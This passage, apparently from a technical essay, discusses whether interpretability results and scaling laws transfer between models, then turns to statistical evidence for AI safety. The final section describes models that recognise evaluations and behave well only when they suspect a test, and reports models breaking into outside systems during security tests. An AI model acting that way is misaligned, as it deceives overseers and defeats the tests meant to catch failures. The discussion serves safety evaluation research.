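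Unrelated features can also reach such scores by chance if they are active often enough. Two unrelated features each active on half of all tokens would score about 0.33. A Pythia feature active on every token would score 0.4 against any Mamba feature active on 40 percent of tokens, whatever either represented. The researchers acknowledge that they have no baseline from random pairs. They also note that Pythia's larger set of features gives each Mamba feature more chances of a good match, which may inflate the scores.

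One of the few Mamba features below the threshold responded to a mixture of things, including slashes in web addresses and the hyphen in "K-12". Its closest match in Pythia responded mainly to line breaks after times in tables. Nagaraj and colleagues suggest that Mamba's fixed-size summary makes it use the same features for different rare kinds of formatting. They offer this only as a hypothesis, since Mamba's smaller set of features could have the same effect.

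Another comparison suggests that the architectures differ. In *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks*, Mohan, Gupta and colleagues (2026) disturbed parts of Mamba's activations that seemed to store facts, and did something similar to GPT-2 Small, a transformer of about the same size. They then measured perplexity, which is high when a model predicts badly, on nine kinds of fact. Perplexity rose for all nine in Mamba, by 46 to 475 percent, while in GPT-2 it fell for seven and rose by about 20 percent for the other two.

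Mohan and colleagues take this as a sign that Mamba stores facts in relatively few, overlapping places. But their method classed 668 of 768 parts of a Mamba layer as sensitive, so they may have disturbed most of the layer. Even if they are right, their result doesn't contradict the Wikipedia comparison, because two models can have features that are active on similar tokens and still store facts differently.

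### Similarity that depends on the measure

Many studies compare whole layers instead of individual features. A popular measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA), shows how far two models agree about which inputs resemble each other. If X and Y hold the two models' centred activations, with one row per input, then

CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖ ‖ is the overall size of a matrix. A score of 1 means that the patterns of resemblance are the same, up to scale. Scores of this kind led Huh and colleagues to propose the Platonic Representation Hypothesis in 2024, which holds that networks become more alike as they grow, even when some learn from images and others from text. This is a stronger form of the universality that Olah and colleagues had in mind.

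Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that larger networks score higher on similarity measures even when they have nothing in common. With a fixed number of inputs, wider layers produce more similarity by chance. Researchers also often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. Deeper networks are therefore more likely to get a high score by chance, since two 12-layer networks allow 144 comparisons and two 80-layer networks allow 6,400.

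To correct for both effects, they repeatedly shuffled the inputs of one model, so that each image, for instance, was paired with the wrong caption. They counted only similarity above what the shuffled data usually produced. The apparent convergence of whole representations then largely disappeared. The models still matched on which inputs were nearest neighbours, but not on the distances between them. Two networks may both place a photo of a beagle next to other dogs, but at different distances. Gröger and colleagues propose a narrower hypothesis, that networks converge on local neighbourhoods. On the ladder of claims, this resembles keeping a claim about order and dropping one about amounts.

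Similarity between models can also vary by layer. Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, gave 800 reasoning problems to 14 transformers from eight families. In each model, they found the first layer where a probe could predict better than chance whether the answer would be correct, and treated this as the point where the model settles on an answer. Average CKA between models was 0.875 before that point and 0.274 after it. They concluded that the models represent problems in similar ways but produce answers in different ways.

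Chance similarity may have raised both figures, because most of these models' layers have more dimensions than there were problems. Chance can't easily explain the drop, since a transformer's later layers are as wide as its earlier ones. But another analysis in the same paper gives a CKA of 0.917 for deep layers, which is hard to reconcile with 0.274, so the size of the drop is uncertain. Models with random weights were also more alike (0.864) than trained ones (0.612). Much of the similarity therefore seems to come from the transformer design, and that part would not carry over to an architecture without it.

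Usama and Chang also switched off individual attention heads in six models. In the four models they label as using multi-head attention, where each head has its own keys and values (the numbers it uses to select and pass on information), switching off the most important head changed 43 to 63 percent of answers. In the other two, which use grouped-query attention, where several heads share keys and values, it changed 20 percent. They concluded that findings about heads may not transfer between the two designs. However, three of the four multi-head labels appear to be wrong. Two of those models belong to the Qwen 2.5 family, which its developers describe as using grouped-query attention, and a third, the small Gemma 1 model, shares one set of keys and values among all its heads. That leaves only one true multi-head model, so the experiment doesn't show that attention design explains the differences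 between models.

### Moving a direction from one model to another

Researchers can also take a tool from one model and see whether it works in another, instead of scoring similarity. Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) did this in *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific* with 11 transformers from five families, ranging from 1 to 72 billion weights, which gives 110 ordered pairs. For each pair, they ran both models on the same prompts and fitted a linear map from the source model's activations to the target model's.

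They moved three tools through these maps: a direction that makes a model refuse requests, one that scores answers for correctness, and one that detects positive or negative sentiment. To measure success, they compared each tool with the target's own version:

recovery = (effect of the moved tool − baseline) / (effect of the target's own tool − baseline)

If a model refuses no harmless requests by itself, 90 percent of them with its own direction and 49 percent with the moved one, recovery is 54 percent. Average recovery for refusal was also 54 percent with maps fitted to ordinary questions. It rose to 102 percent when the fitting data also included 16 harmful and 16 harmless requests. Random directions recovered at most 1 percent, and a map fitted only to school mathematics problems recovered 2 percent.

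Armstrong and colleagues attribute these differences to what the fitting data cover. A linear map learns nothing about directions in which its fitting data never vary. If none of the prompts differ in harmfulness, nothing in the fitting makes the map carry that difference across. They think this also explains earlier reports that maps between models fail outside the subject they were fitted to. Other researchers had found that mapped directions changed behaviour no more than random ones did.

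The 102 percent greatly overstates how much carries over. A model's refusal direction is the average difference between its activations for harmful and harmless requests, so any map that fits both kinds of request well will turn the source model's direction into roughly the target's. The 54 percent from ordinary questions is better evidence that the two models already correspond, and it still shows that a good deal carries over. All 11 models were transformers, and the team did not test circuits or features from sparse autoencoders.

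### Why the results conflict less than they seem to

Two models can have a low CKA even if a direction transfers successfully between them. Suppose model X represents only one feature, s, with a variance of 1. Model Y represents both s and an unrelated feature u, whose standard deviation is three times as large. CKA is then 1/√(1² + 9²), or about 0.11, yet a linear map can read s from Y perfectly by ignoring u. CKA gives most weight to whatever varies most, while transferring a direction requires only one feature to correspond. The later layers of two models could therefore differ greatly overall and still share a direction for refusal.

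Depth explains some of the remaining difference. Armstrong and colleagues tested refusal halfway through nearly every model and measured an average CKA of 0.84, close to the 0.875 that Usama and Chang found in layers before the answer is settled.

Information about correctness can be easy to read in many models while having little effect on what they do, and the studies also differ in whether they tested for that effect. Usama and Chang predicted correctness across models with 66 percent accuracy, only slightly better than the 62.9 percent from always guessing the more common outcome. When they removed that information, just 1.5 to 5.5 percent of answers changed. Armstrong and colleagues transferred correctness directions between models more successfully, but used them only to score answers, not to steer the models.

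### Causal evidence

Joshi and colleagues argue that claims about mechanisms need causal evidence before anyone can expect them to generalise. They use the computer scientist Judea Pearl's three levels of causal question, where evidence at one level doesn't justify a claim at the next. An associational claim about refusal says that certain activations predict when a model will refuse. An interventional claim says that changing those activations changes how often it refuses. A counterfactual claim says that, for one particular prompt, the model would have refused if an activation had been different.

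Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers and judged that about half could be read as stronger than their evidence. The count depends on how one reads verbs such as "encodes", and they attribute the gap to unsettled terminology rather than unreliable findings. Their examples still show the risk of claiming too much. Switching off a circuit may change a model's behaviour, but this does not show that only that circuit can produce the behaviour.

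Nanda, Engels and colleagues, who want interpretability to be tested on practical tasks, could object that a tool which works needs no further theory. Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a test task is informative only if it depends on something that persists when conditions change. This is close to Woodward's idea of invariance, and it seems right but incomplete. An intervention on one transformer is direct evidence only about that transformer. To predict the result in Mamba, a researcher must also know which parts of the transformer the effect depends on.

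None of the 2026 comparisons meets both requirements. The Wikipedia study compared a transformer with a state-space model, but it recorded only which features were active together. The refusal experiments intervened in many models, but all of them were transformers. A stronger test would be to find a feature in Pythia, identify its match in Mamba, and check whether changing each has the same effect.

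### The most specific level that has lasted

Vocabulary has carried over most widely. Researchers now describe convolutional networks, transformers and state-space models in terms of features and circuits. But shared vocabulary is the weakest form of survival, and the words don't always keep their meaning. Nagaraj and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to expand 768 dimensions into 12,288 features, in order to separate features that share neurons. Mohan and colleagues used one to compress 768 dimensions into 230, in order to summarise the layer. Both groups use the word "features", but comparing how many features the two methods find would be meaningless.

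Explanations of particular circuits have been the least durable. The circuits change with the wording of a task, and researchers also revise their explanations of networks that haven't changed. Barez and colleagues describe one such case, involving small networks trained on group operations, a kind of abstract arithmetic. One team explained the networks' algorithm in 2023, another argued in 2024 that this explanation was incomplete, and a third showed in 2025 that both explanations were incomplete.

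The most specific findings that have clearly carried over are about the kind of mechanism a network uses, and only a few of those have. Induction is the best example, since it recurs across model sizes and wordings, and also in Mamba, where different parts carry it out. Trott suggests that induction heads are good candidates for carrying over because copying earlier sequences directly helps a model predict text. Developers have changed much else about language models since 2021, but most still train them to predict text.

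Steering has carried over as a general method, though its settings have not. Mohan and colleagues multiplied selected activations in seven state-space models and improved performance on six benchmarks by an average of 8.27 percent, but they had to find the right layers and tune the settings for each model. In mixture-of-experts models, changing an activation in one layer can also change which experts later layers use, so it is hard to tell whether an effect comes from the activation itself or from the change of experts.

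The safest prediction about the internals of a new language model is therefore that some part of it will complete repeated sequences. Researchers will still have to find out which part does this and how.

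## Laws that keep their form while the numbers are measured again

Most precise claims in machine learning have needed refitting, and the claims that have lasted have mostly been imprecise. Physicists seldom have to choose between precision and durability. Ohm's law has the same form for copper and carbon, and engineers look up or measure each material's resistance. On the ladder of claims, such a law settles the form or exponent but leaves the coefficients open. Some theorists now argue that deep learning has such laws too.

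### Why different materials share an exponent

At high pressure, liquid water and steam can exist side by side at any temperature up to 374 °C. As the temperature rises towards that critical point, the liquid becomes lighter and the steam denser, until they are the same. Close to the critical point,

density difference = B · (1 − T/T_c)^0.326

where T is the absolute temperature and T_c its critical value. Getting eight times closer to T_c roughly halves the difference. Carbon dioxide has a critical temperature of 31 °C and a different B, but the same exponent. So does the magnetisation of a heated magnet whose atoms can point only up or down, although a magnet has little else in common with steam.

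Physicists say these systems belong to one universality class, meaning they differ in detail but obey laws with the same exponents. Kenneth Wilson explained why in the early 1970s. Far from the critical point, each molecule mainly affects its neighbours, so the details of the molecules matter. Near the critical point, fluctuations spread over regions far larger than a molecule. A physicist can then replace small blocks of molecules by their averages, and repeat this with larger and larger blocks. Most differences between materials shrink at every step. The few that persist include the number of dimensions and the number of directions in which the atoms can point. The exponent is 1/8 in a magnetic film thin enough to count as two-dimensional, and about 0.37 in a magnet whose atoms can point in any direction.

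The universality class therefore has known boundaries, and within them the exponent is exact and durable. But a boiler designer needs to know water's critical temperature, 374 °C, which the theory of universality doesn't supply.

### Numbers that predict a change of kind

The Reynolds number shows that a quantity can also settle a qualitative question. For a fluid in a pipe, it is

Re = density × speed × diameter / viscosity

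and it has no units. Below about 2,000 the flow is normally smooth, and above about 4,000 it is normally turbulent. Water moving at 5 centimetres a second through a pipe 2 centimetres wide has a Reynolds number of about 1,000. At ten times the speed the number is about 10,000, and the flow breaks up into eddies. Nobody needs to calculate the path of a single eddy to predict this, and the same thresholds serve for oil and air. They are not quite laws of nature, since experimenters who remove nearly all disturbances have kept the flow smooth up to about 100,000.

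Simon and colleagues use the Reynolds number as a model for what theory could do in deep learning, and they give an example from neural networks. Two copies of a small network learn the same task, but one has its output multiplied by 0.1 and the other by 30. In the first, which theorists call the "rich" regime, the weights have to grow a lot, and they line up with the features that matter for the task. In the second, the "lazy" regime, the loss still falls, but the weights hardly move and the network doesn't learn features.

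### Learning mechanics

Simon and colleagues model their "learning mechanics" on the mechanics of physics, and they write that "No mechanics is a qualitative science". They offer five lines of evidence that such a theory is emerging:

- Theorists can solve some simplified networks exactly, such as networks without nonlinear steps.
- Networks become easier to analyse in certain limits, such as infinite width.
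- Simple empirical laws describe some overall quantities, such as the loss.
- Theorists can work out how some training settings, such as the learning rate, should change with others.
- Some behaviour recurs across very different systems. For example, image generators with different architectures can produce nearly identical pictures from the same random noise.

One of the empirical laws is simple enough to derive. Suppose the loss along one direction is ½sw², where w is a weight and s is the sharpness, or how steeply the loss curves. The gradient is sw, so a training step with learning rate η multiplies w by (1 − ηs). If s is greater than 2/η, this factor is below −1, and each step overshoots by more than the last. In 2021 Jeremy Cohen and others found that the sharpness of real networks rises during training until it reaches about 2/η, then stays there, near 200 for a learning rate of 0.01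 and near 100 for 0.02. The law gives an exact number, and it held for three architectures. It applies to training that uses all the data in every step, which nobody does with large models, and theorists are still extending it to other methods.

Such limits are compatible with the programme, because Simon and colleagues want a theory that states where it stops working. They expect theirs to break down for many small or specially built networks. They also don't want it to replace interpretability, which they call the biology of deep learning. They describe interpretability as largely qualitative for now, and find this natural because nobody can write an equation for what makes a picture a dog. In an interview published by Imbue, an AI company that funds his research, Simon said that explaining thought from quantum physics alone would be very difficult, but explaining why neurons fire without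 atomic physics would be impossible. He and his colleagues hope that researchers could use a mechanics to test assumptions behind interpretability research, such as the idea that features are directions.

So their slogan applies to only one level of description, and Olah and Jermyn could accept it while continuing to look at curve detectors.

### Liu and Gore's fixed exponents

The boldest proposal of this kind comes from Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*. They argue that today's language models form a universality class, in which the loss is

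L = c₁/τ^(1/3) + c₂/m + c₃/ℓ + E

Here m is the network's width, ℓ is its number of layers, and E is the floor. Training time, τ, is the sum of the learning rates over all steps. The exponents are 1/3, 1 and 1, and each has its own proposed mechanism.

The exponent for training time comes from the softmax function, which turns a model's scores for possible next tokens into probabilities. It raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total. If two tokens have scores of 1 and 0, the first gets a probability of 73 percent, and if the model multiplies both scores by 5, it gets 99.3 percent. In ordinary text a few tokens are usually far more likely than the rest, so the model has to keep scaling its scores up. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Universal One-third Time Scaling in Learning Peaked Distributions*, derived the exponent from this. If β is the scale of the scores, the argument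 goes roughly as follows:

1. Once β is large, nearly all the loss comes from cases where the top two tokens are almost tied. The share of such cases is proportional to 1/β, and so is the loss.
2. The gradient is the slope of the loss, so it is proportional to 1/β².
3. Training raises β at a rate proportional to the gradient. β³ therefore grows in proportion to τ.
4. So β grows as τ^(1/3), and the loss falls as 1/τ^(1/3).

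Halving this part of the loss takes eight times as much training. The argument doesn't depend on what the text is about. A different collection of text may have more near-ties, which raises c₁, but their share still shrinks as 1/β. *Emergent One-Third Scaling Law as Attention Tries to Concentrate* (2026) extends the argument to the softmaxes inside a model's attention heads, each of which can add a term of the same form.

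The width term comes from superposition. Random directions overlap by about 1/√m, as before, and the error in the loss is proportional to the square of the overlap, or 1/m. How often each feature occurs affects how much the overlaps add to the loss, and so changes c₂. For depth, Liu and Gore point to evidence that the layers of a language model make many small, similar corrections. If the layers' errors are independent, averaging ℓ of them leaves a squared error proportional to 1/ℓ. A different activation function might reduce each layer's error, which would lower c₃. If the layers instead approximated one smooth process in small steps, the exponent would be 3 rather than 1.

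### From width and depth to model size

Scaling laws usually give the loss in terms of the number of weights, N, and Liu and Gore's exponent for N follows from the others. A transformer has about 12m²ℓ weights, so ℓ = N/(12m²), and the part of the loss due to size is

c₂/m + 12c₃m²/N

For a fixed N, this is lowest where its slope is zero:

−c₂/m² + 24c₃m/N = 0, so m³ = c₂N/(24c₃)

The best width therefore grows as N^(1/3). Depth is N/(12m²), so it grows as N^(1/3) too, and both terms of the loss shrink as 1/N^(1/3). A network with eight times as many weights should be twice as wide and twice as deep, and this part of its loss will be half as large.

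The best ratio of width to depth is c₂/(2c₃), which is about 64 for the Chinchilla models. A designer doesn't have to match it exactly, because any ratio from about 20 to 180 adds less than 5 percent to the loss above the floor. The number of tokens per weight is more sensitive. If tokens can stand in for training time, the best number is the cube of the ratio between the coefficients for data and model size, so a 10 percent error in that ratio changes the recommendation by about a third. Even if the exponents are fixed forever, developers have to measure the coefficients to plan a training run. Liu and Gore agree, and they call for research on coefficients in their subtitle.

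### How good is the evidence for one third?

Liu and Gore fitted their equations to losses from three families of models, and the curves match well. They measured the losses for one family, Pythia, and took the other two sets from earlier work. When they let the exponent for training time vary, they got values between 0.31 and 0.37 for four Pythia models. This is respectable support, but most of their fits fixed the exponents in advance and adjusted only the coefficients. They also left out runs with too little training, where they don't expect the equation to hold.

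Exponents are hard to tell apart using small training runs. Suppose that runs on 1, 8 and 64 units of data reach losses of 2.5, 2.25 and 2.125, as an exponent of 1/3 requires. A curve with an exponent of 0.28 can pass through the first two points and miss the third by only 0.015. At about 260,000 units the curves differ by 0.057, which is a large gap for a developer, but the developer would see it only after paying for the larger run. The two analyses of the Chinchilla data gave data exponents of 0.28 and 0.37, a range that includes 1/3 but is too wide to single it out.

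The mechanism also has a gap. In the Pythia models, β grew at about the predicted rate for a while and then stopped, while the loss kept falling as before. Liu and colleagues think the weights were by then improving by changing direction instead of growing, but their derivation doesn't cover that case.

In the same year, Simon and colleagues said that the exponents of real models don't look like simple fractions and that no theory can yet predict them reliably. The more common view is that the exponents come from the data. If some facts and skills are common and others increasingly rare, and a model learns the common ones first, its loss can fall as a power law whose exponent depends on how quickly the frequencies drop. One theory of this type, based on the statistics of language, predicts an exponent of 0.14 to 0.19. Liu and Gore suggest that this theory describes early training and theirs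 describes later training. They may be right, but this makes their own theory harder to refute unless they can say in advance when the first regime ends and the second begins.

### Does the optimiser change the exponent?

Ramani and Jain (2026), in *On the Optimizer Dependence of Neural Scaling Laws*, found that changing the optimiser changed the exponents in a simplified model. If such details affected only the coefficients, the exponents would have stayed the same. The model's inner weights are random and fixed, so training fits only the last layer. The data vary much more in some directions than in others, and a parameter s sets how unequal this variation is. They take a value of about 1 to be typical of language. They fitted the exponent for model size under several optimisers, including simple stand-ins for AdamW and Muon.

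| Optimiser | s = 0.25 | s = 1 | s = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | 0.30 | 0.12 | 0.01 |
| AdamW stand-in | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Muon stand-in | 0.35 | 0.31 | 0.22 |
| Natural gradient | 0.35 | 0.31 | 0.20 |

With an exponent of 0.12, doubling the network removes 8 percent of the loss, and with 0.31 it removes 19 percent. After ten doublings, 44 percent of the loss remains with the first exponent and 12 percent with the second. Ramani and Jain attribute the difference to gradient descent learning directions with little variation very slowly, while the better optimisers learn all directions at similar speeds.

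This is a counterexample to any claim that exponents never depend on the optimiser. It is weaker evidence about Liu and Gore's class, because the model has no softmax and learns no features. Gradient descent also ran for 2,000 steps at every size, whereas the natural-gradient method solved the problem directly, so part of the gap may come from large networks that were still far from converging. Results from real language models also suggest that Muon does not have a better exponent than AdamW. If it did, its advantage would grow with size, but Ramani and Jain cite a study in which the advantage shrank from about 1.4 times at small sizes to 1.1 times at 1.2 billion weights. In another study, with more careful tuning, it held at about 1.4 times.

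"The exponent" can also refer to more than one quantity. In *Optimizer-dependent training dynamics converge to the same one-third optimal data scaling*, Lee, Basil and colleagues (2026) trained a single softmax layer with seven optimisers. They split the loss into a part due to scores that are still too small and a part due to weights that point in slightly the wrong direction. Within a single run, the two parts fell with exponents of 0.35 and 0.33 under plain gradient descent, but 0.48 and 0.08 under Adam. When they retuned the learning rate for each amount of data, the lowest loss they could reach fell with an exponent of 0.341 under both optimisers.

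Their explanation is a trade-off. An optimiser that scales up the scores faster corrects the direction more slowly, in such a way that

2 × (exponent for scale) + (exponent for direction) ≈ 1

and the exponent after tuning is a third of this sum. Six of the seven optimisers came within 2.5 percent of 1/3. But the test was on one layer without weight decay, and Liu and Gore are both among the authors, so Lee and colleagues haven't provided an independent check.

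### Efficiency factors

Volkova, Safaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Scaling Laws for Optimizers*, tested five optimisers on real language models with up to 1.5 billion weights, in more than 250 training runs. They first fitted a separate scaling law for each optimiser, but the fits were unstable. Leaving out one run could change a coefficient and its exponent a great deal while hardly moving the curve. For AdamW, the coefficient for model size was 4,966 ± 4,612. The data exponents ranged from 0.24 for Scion to 0.38 for AdamW, but because of this instability, the differences are weaker support for Ramani and Jain than they appear.

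Volkova and colleagues then took the exponents from AdamW and kept them for every other optimiser:

L = A/(ρ_N · N)^a + B/(ρ_D · D)^b + E

Only the efficiency factors ρ_N and ρ_D depend on the optimiser. If an optimiser's ρ_D is 2, a model trained with it learns as much from one trillion tokens as a model trained with AdamW would from two trillion. ρ_N was close to 1 for every optimiser, so they differed almost entirely in how well they used data.

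This law fitted the existing runs less closely than the separate fits did, with errors at least about three times as large. But when Volkova and colleagues fitted both to models below a billion weights and predicted the losses at 1.5 billion, the shared law's error was less than half as large. The extra flexibility of the separate fits had mostly gone into fitting noise. The result doesn't prove that the exponents are equal, because they assumed that, and 1.5 billion is only a short extrapolation. In their theoretical analysis of a simpler problem, a faster optimiser does get a better exponent.

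The efficiency factors did not transfer well between model families. Muon's ρ_D was 2.08 for one family and 1.41 for another with a different design and training data.

### When loss curves collapse

Researchers don't need to know the exponents to check whether a family of models shares a law. In *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks*, Qiu, Xiao and colleagues (2025) trained models of several sizes, each for the length of time that suited its size. They subtracted the irreducible loss from each model's loss, then divided the remaining loss and the computation by their final values. The resulting curves for different sizes matched almost exactly.

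The usual scaling law explains why. Suppose that size and data both have an exponent of 1/3. At the best split they then contribute equally to the final loss above the floor, say one half each after rescaling. When a fraction x of the training is done, the rescaled loss is

½ + ½ · x^(−1/3)

After an eighth of its training, every model in the family has a loss 1.5 times its final value, whatever its number of weights, if both losses are measured above the floor.

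In transformers with 10 to 80 million weights, the curves often matched more closely than those from repeated runs of one model with different random seeds. The shape of the shared curve depended on how the learning rate changed during training, so each schedule needs its own curve. The collapse also fails when training is scaled badly with model size. When Qiu and colleagues deliberately scaled the learning rate badly, the curves separated even at small sizes where the final losses were virtually identical. The curves also separated when they let the amount of data grow too quickly with model size.

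### Reusing a learning rate on a wider network

The learning rate is the most important setting to get right, but nobody can afford to train a very large model ten times to find the best value. Simon compares the problem to testing a small model of a bridge. The test is useful only if the engineer knows how strength and weight change with size, since an ant, unlike a person, can carry many times its own weight.

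Maximal update parameterisation, or µP, provides the equivalent law for network width. A neuron in a layer of width m adds up m inputs. At the start the weights are random, so positive and negative contributions mostly cancel and the sum grows only as √m. The initial weights should therefore shrink as 1/√m. Updates add up, because the gradient moves every weight so that it pushes the sum in the same direction, and their combined effect grows as m. With an optimiser like Adam, whose steps are about as large as the learning rate whatever the size of the gradient, the learning rate for the inner layers has to shrink as 1/m to stop updates from having too strong an effect in wide networks. If 0.008 works at a width of 256, the rule gives 0.0005 at 4,096.

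In the original 2022 test, Greg Yang, Edward Hu and colleagues tuned a model with 40 million weights and used its settings to train one with 6.7 billion. The larger model beat the published GPT-3 model of the same size, and the tuning took 7 percent as much compute as training the larger model once. Models have since grown several hundred times larger, and variants of the method are now a normal part of scaling up.

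This may be the clearest case in deep learning of a relationship that is exact, useful and durable. Developers still have to find the best learning rate by experiment, but they only need to do so on a small model. The theory strictly applies to infinitely wide networks, and Simon and colleagues say that it doesn't fully explain why the method works so well at ordinary widths. The original rule covers only changes in width. Later work extended it to depth, and longer training needs a further correction. One study of language models found that the best learning rate is proportional to the amount of data to the power −0.32, so ten times the data requires about half the rate. A developer who tunes on a short run without correcting for this will set the rate too high for a longer one, even if they adjust for width.

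### What has to be measured again

A law of this kind is useful only if its limits are stated. Liu and Gore's law requires a softmax and text in which a few tokens are much more likely than the rest. Expressing it in terms of the amount of data instead of training time also requires training that uses most of the text only once. The law describes how a model learns to predict text, not the reinforcement learning that follows. Liu and Gore expect mixture-of-experts models to have the same exponents but different coefficients, a prediction others can test.

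Designers can also cross the boundaries on purpose. Liu and colleagues suggest that future models might avoid choosing among the whole vocabulary at once, which could take them out of the class and let the loss fall faster. If the one-third law is true, it identifies a problem that developers who believe it have a reason to design around, whereas no engineer can escape Carnot's limit by redesigning the engine.

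Inside the boundaries, a fixed form reduces the number of runs needed for refitting. A separate scaling law for a new optimiser has five constants, whereas the shared law has two. In the earlier example with losses of 2.5 and 2.25, someone who trusts the exponent of 1/3 can work out the coefficient (0.5) and the floor (2.0) from those two runs. A third run then tests the exponent. A developer who skips it won't find out that the new system no longer belongs to the class until the large model's loss differs from the prediction.

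## When a lasting generalisation is too weak for safety

A developer who trusts the wrong scaling law wastes money on a badly planned model, but trusting the wrong safety claim can harm people who have never used the model. How strong a claim needs to be depends on the question it is used to answer. "Newer models misbehave less than older ones" could well stay true for years, yet it is of little use to someone deciding whether to release a particular model.

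### Five kinds of question

| Question | What would answer it | Is a qualitative claim enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Can this failure happen? | One confirmed case, or a mechanism that would produce it | Yes |
| Which option is safer? | A ranking that holds under the conditions of use | Often |
| How often will it happen? | A rate with a margin of error | No |
| When will models cross a threshold? | The location of the threshold and the speed of progress towards it | No |
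| Is the failure absent? | A low enough upper limit on the rate, or a barrier that makes the failure impossible | Only if there is such a barrier |

In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The incidents were enough to show that this can happen, and companies acted without waiting for a failure rate. Cotra (2026) notes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that after a wave of incidents in which models misbehaved, OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing reinforcement learning to improve safety.

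A safety ranking is enough for a company that has to release one of two models. But the company can usually release neither, and a ranking can't show whether the safer model is safe enough.

A barrier can rule out a harm without any numbers. A model with no connection to the internet cannot break into a company on the other side of the world, however capable it is. This reasoning is sound, but it did not apply in Anthropic's four incidents, because a configuration mistake had connected the models to the internet. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation.

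### What 10,000 clean tests show

Suppose that a company tests a new model 10,000 times and sees no failures. If each test fails independently with probability p, the chance of a clean result is (1 − p)^10,000. This equals 5 percent when

p ≈ 3/10,000

If a company tests a model 10,000 times and sees no failures, the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate is about 3 in 10,000. At any higher rate, the company would have seen at least one failure more than 95 percent of the time. The true rate may be far lower, or even zero. But the tests can't rule out a rate of 3 in 10,000, which would mean about 30,000 failures if people used the model 100 million times. To lower the upper bound to 1 in 100 million, the company would need about 300 million tests without a failure.

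Knowing that "newer models fail less" doesn't show that a newer model is safe enough. If the old failure rate was 3 in 10,000, the claim is true whether the new rate is 2.9 in 10,000 or 1 in a billion. The number of failures can also rise while the rate falls. If the rate halves while use grows tenfold, there are five times as many failures.

Even the direction of a difference between models can be hard to establish when failures are rare. Suppose the old model failed twice in 10,000 tests and the new one never did. If both models had the same failure rate, two failures would both come from the old model one time in four.

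The bound also assumes that use resembles testing. If one prompt in 50,000 makes the model fail every time, a random sample of 10,000 prompts has an 82 percent chance of containing no such prompt. If somebody later finds one and posts it online, thousands of people may try it, and the failure rate in use can rise far above the bound.

A model that recognises tests causes a similar problem. Suppose the model suspects a test in nine cases out of ten and always behaves well when it does. Only 1,000 of the 10,000 tests then provide evidence about how it behaves when it suspects nothing. The upper bound on its failure rate in those situations is 3 in 1,000, so 100 million ordinary uses could produce 300,000 failures. Running more tests of the same kind helps much less than the company would expect, because nine-tenths of them add no such evidence. The company may not know that fraction, either.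 Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026), which assesses the dangers from its own models, lists among its limitations that models may be aware of evaluations more often than Anthropic believes.

### Forecasting failures too rare to see

Researchers can sometimes estimate a failure rate without waiting for a failure. Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, start from a prompt's elicitation probability, the chance that the model responds to that prompt with the unwanted behaviour. The chance is negligible for most prompts, and a few prompts carry most of the risk. As people send more prompts, the highest elicitation probability among them is likely to rise.

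Jones and colleagues found that this growth follows a regular form. Let p(n) be the elicitation probability that only one prompt in n exceeds. Then, roughly,

−log p(n) = A · n^(−b)

where A and b are constants that researchers fit to the test results. In an invented example, a company measures the elicitation probabilities of 1,000 prompts, which gives it the first two rows below, and extrapolates to the other two. Each tenfold increase in n multiplies the middle column by 5/6.

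| Share of prompts that are worse | −log₁₀ p | Elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 (measured) | 6 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 (measured) | 5 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 (forecast) | 4.17 | about 1 in 15,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 (forecast) | 3.47 | about 1 in 3,000 |

If the company had collected only one response to each of the 1,000 prompts, it would almost certainly have seen no failures. According to the forecast, the worst of 100,000 prompts is likely to cause a failure about once in every 3,000 attempts.

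When Jones and colleagues used 900 prompts to forecast the risk from 90,000, 86 percent of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true risk. This is impressive for so small a sample, but the margin is wide. If the forecast is 30 failures, the true number could be as low as 3 or as high as 300, and about one forecast in seven misses by more than that. A company could use the method to distinguish a failure that will happen every day from one that will probably never happen, but not to decide between two models whose failure rates differ by half.

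The method also needs the elicitation probabilities themselves, which can be too small to measure by repeated sampling. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes one solution. The researchers steer the model towards harmful responses, so that it produces them often, and then correct for the steering. If q(y) is the steered model's probability of response y and p(y) is the original model's, then

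chance of harm = average over the steered model's responses of p(y)/q(y) for harmful ones and 0 for the rest

For example, suppose that half of the steered model's responses are harmful, and that each harmful response is 500,000 times less probable in the original model. The original model's chance of harm is then 0.5 × 1/500,000, or one in a million. A researcher can estimate this from a few hundred responses, whereas ordinary sampling would take millions.

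This solves the problem for one prompt at a time. A forecast for a whole product still requires test prompts that resemble the ones people will send, as the simple bound does. The forecast also assumes that the curve keeps its form beyond the sample. Jones and colleagues tested this over a hundredfold range, but a company with 100 million users would have to extrapolate much further.

### "Very unlikely"

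Companies mostly rely on argument for the most serious failures, because nobody can run the relevant test. In its August report, Anthropic claims that its models are very unlikely to have severe, undetected harmful tendencies that show up in most situations. Four lines of evidence support the claim: experience with earlier models, experiments in which researchers deliberately tried to train bad behaviour into a model, a review of how the new models were trained, and an assessment of the new models themselves. On its own, each line supports a verdict of only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely".

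Weak pieces of evidence can add up to a strong conclusion if they are independent. If each piece divides the odds of a hidden problem by three (an invented figure), four independent pieces divide them by 81. But two of the four, experience with earlier models and the assessment of the new ones, may both depend on tests that a wary model could pass. If they share that flaw, together they count for little more than one piece, and the odds fall by a factor closer to 27. Levins's robust theorems had the same weakness.

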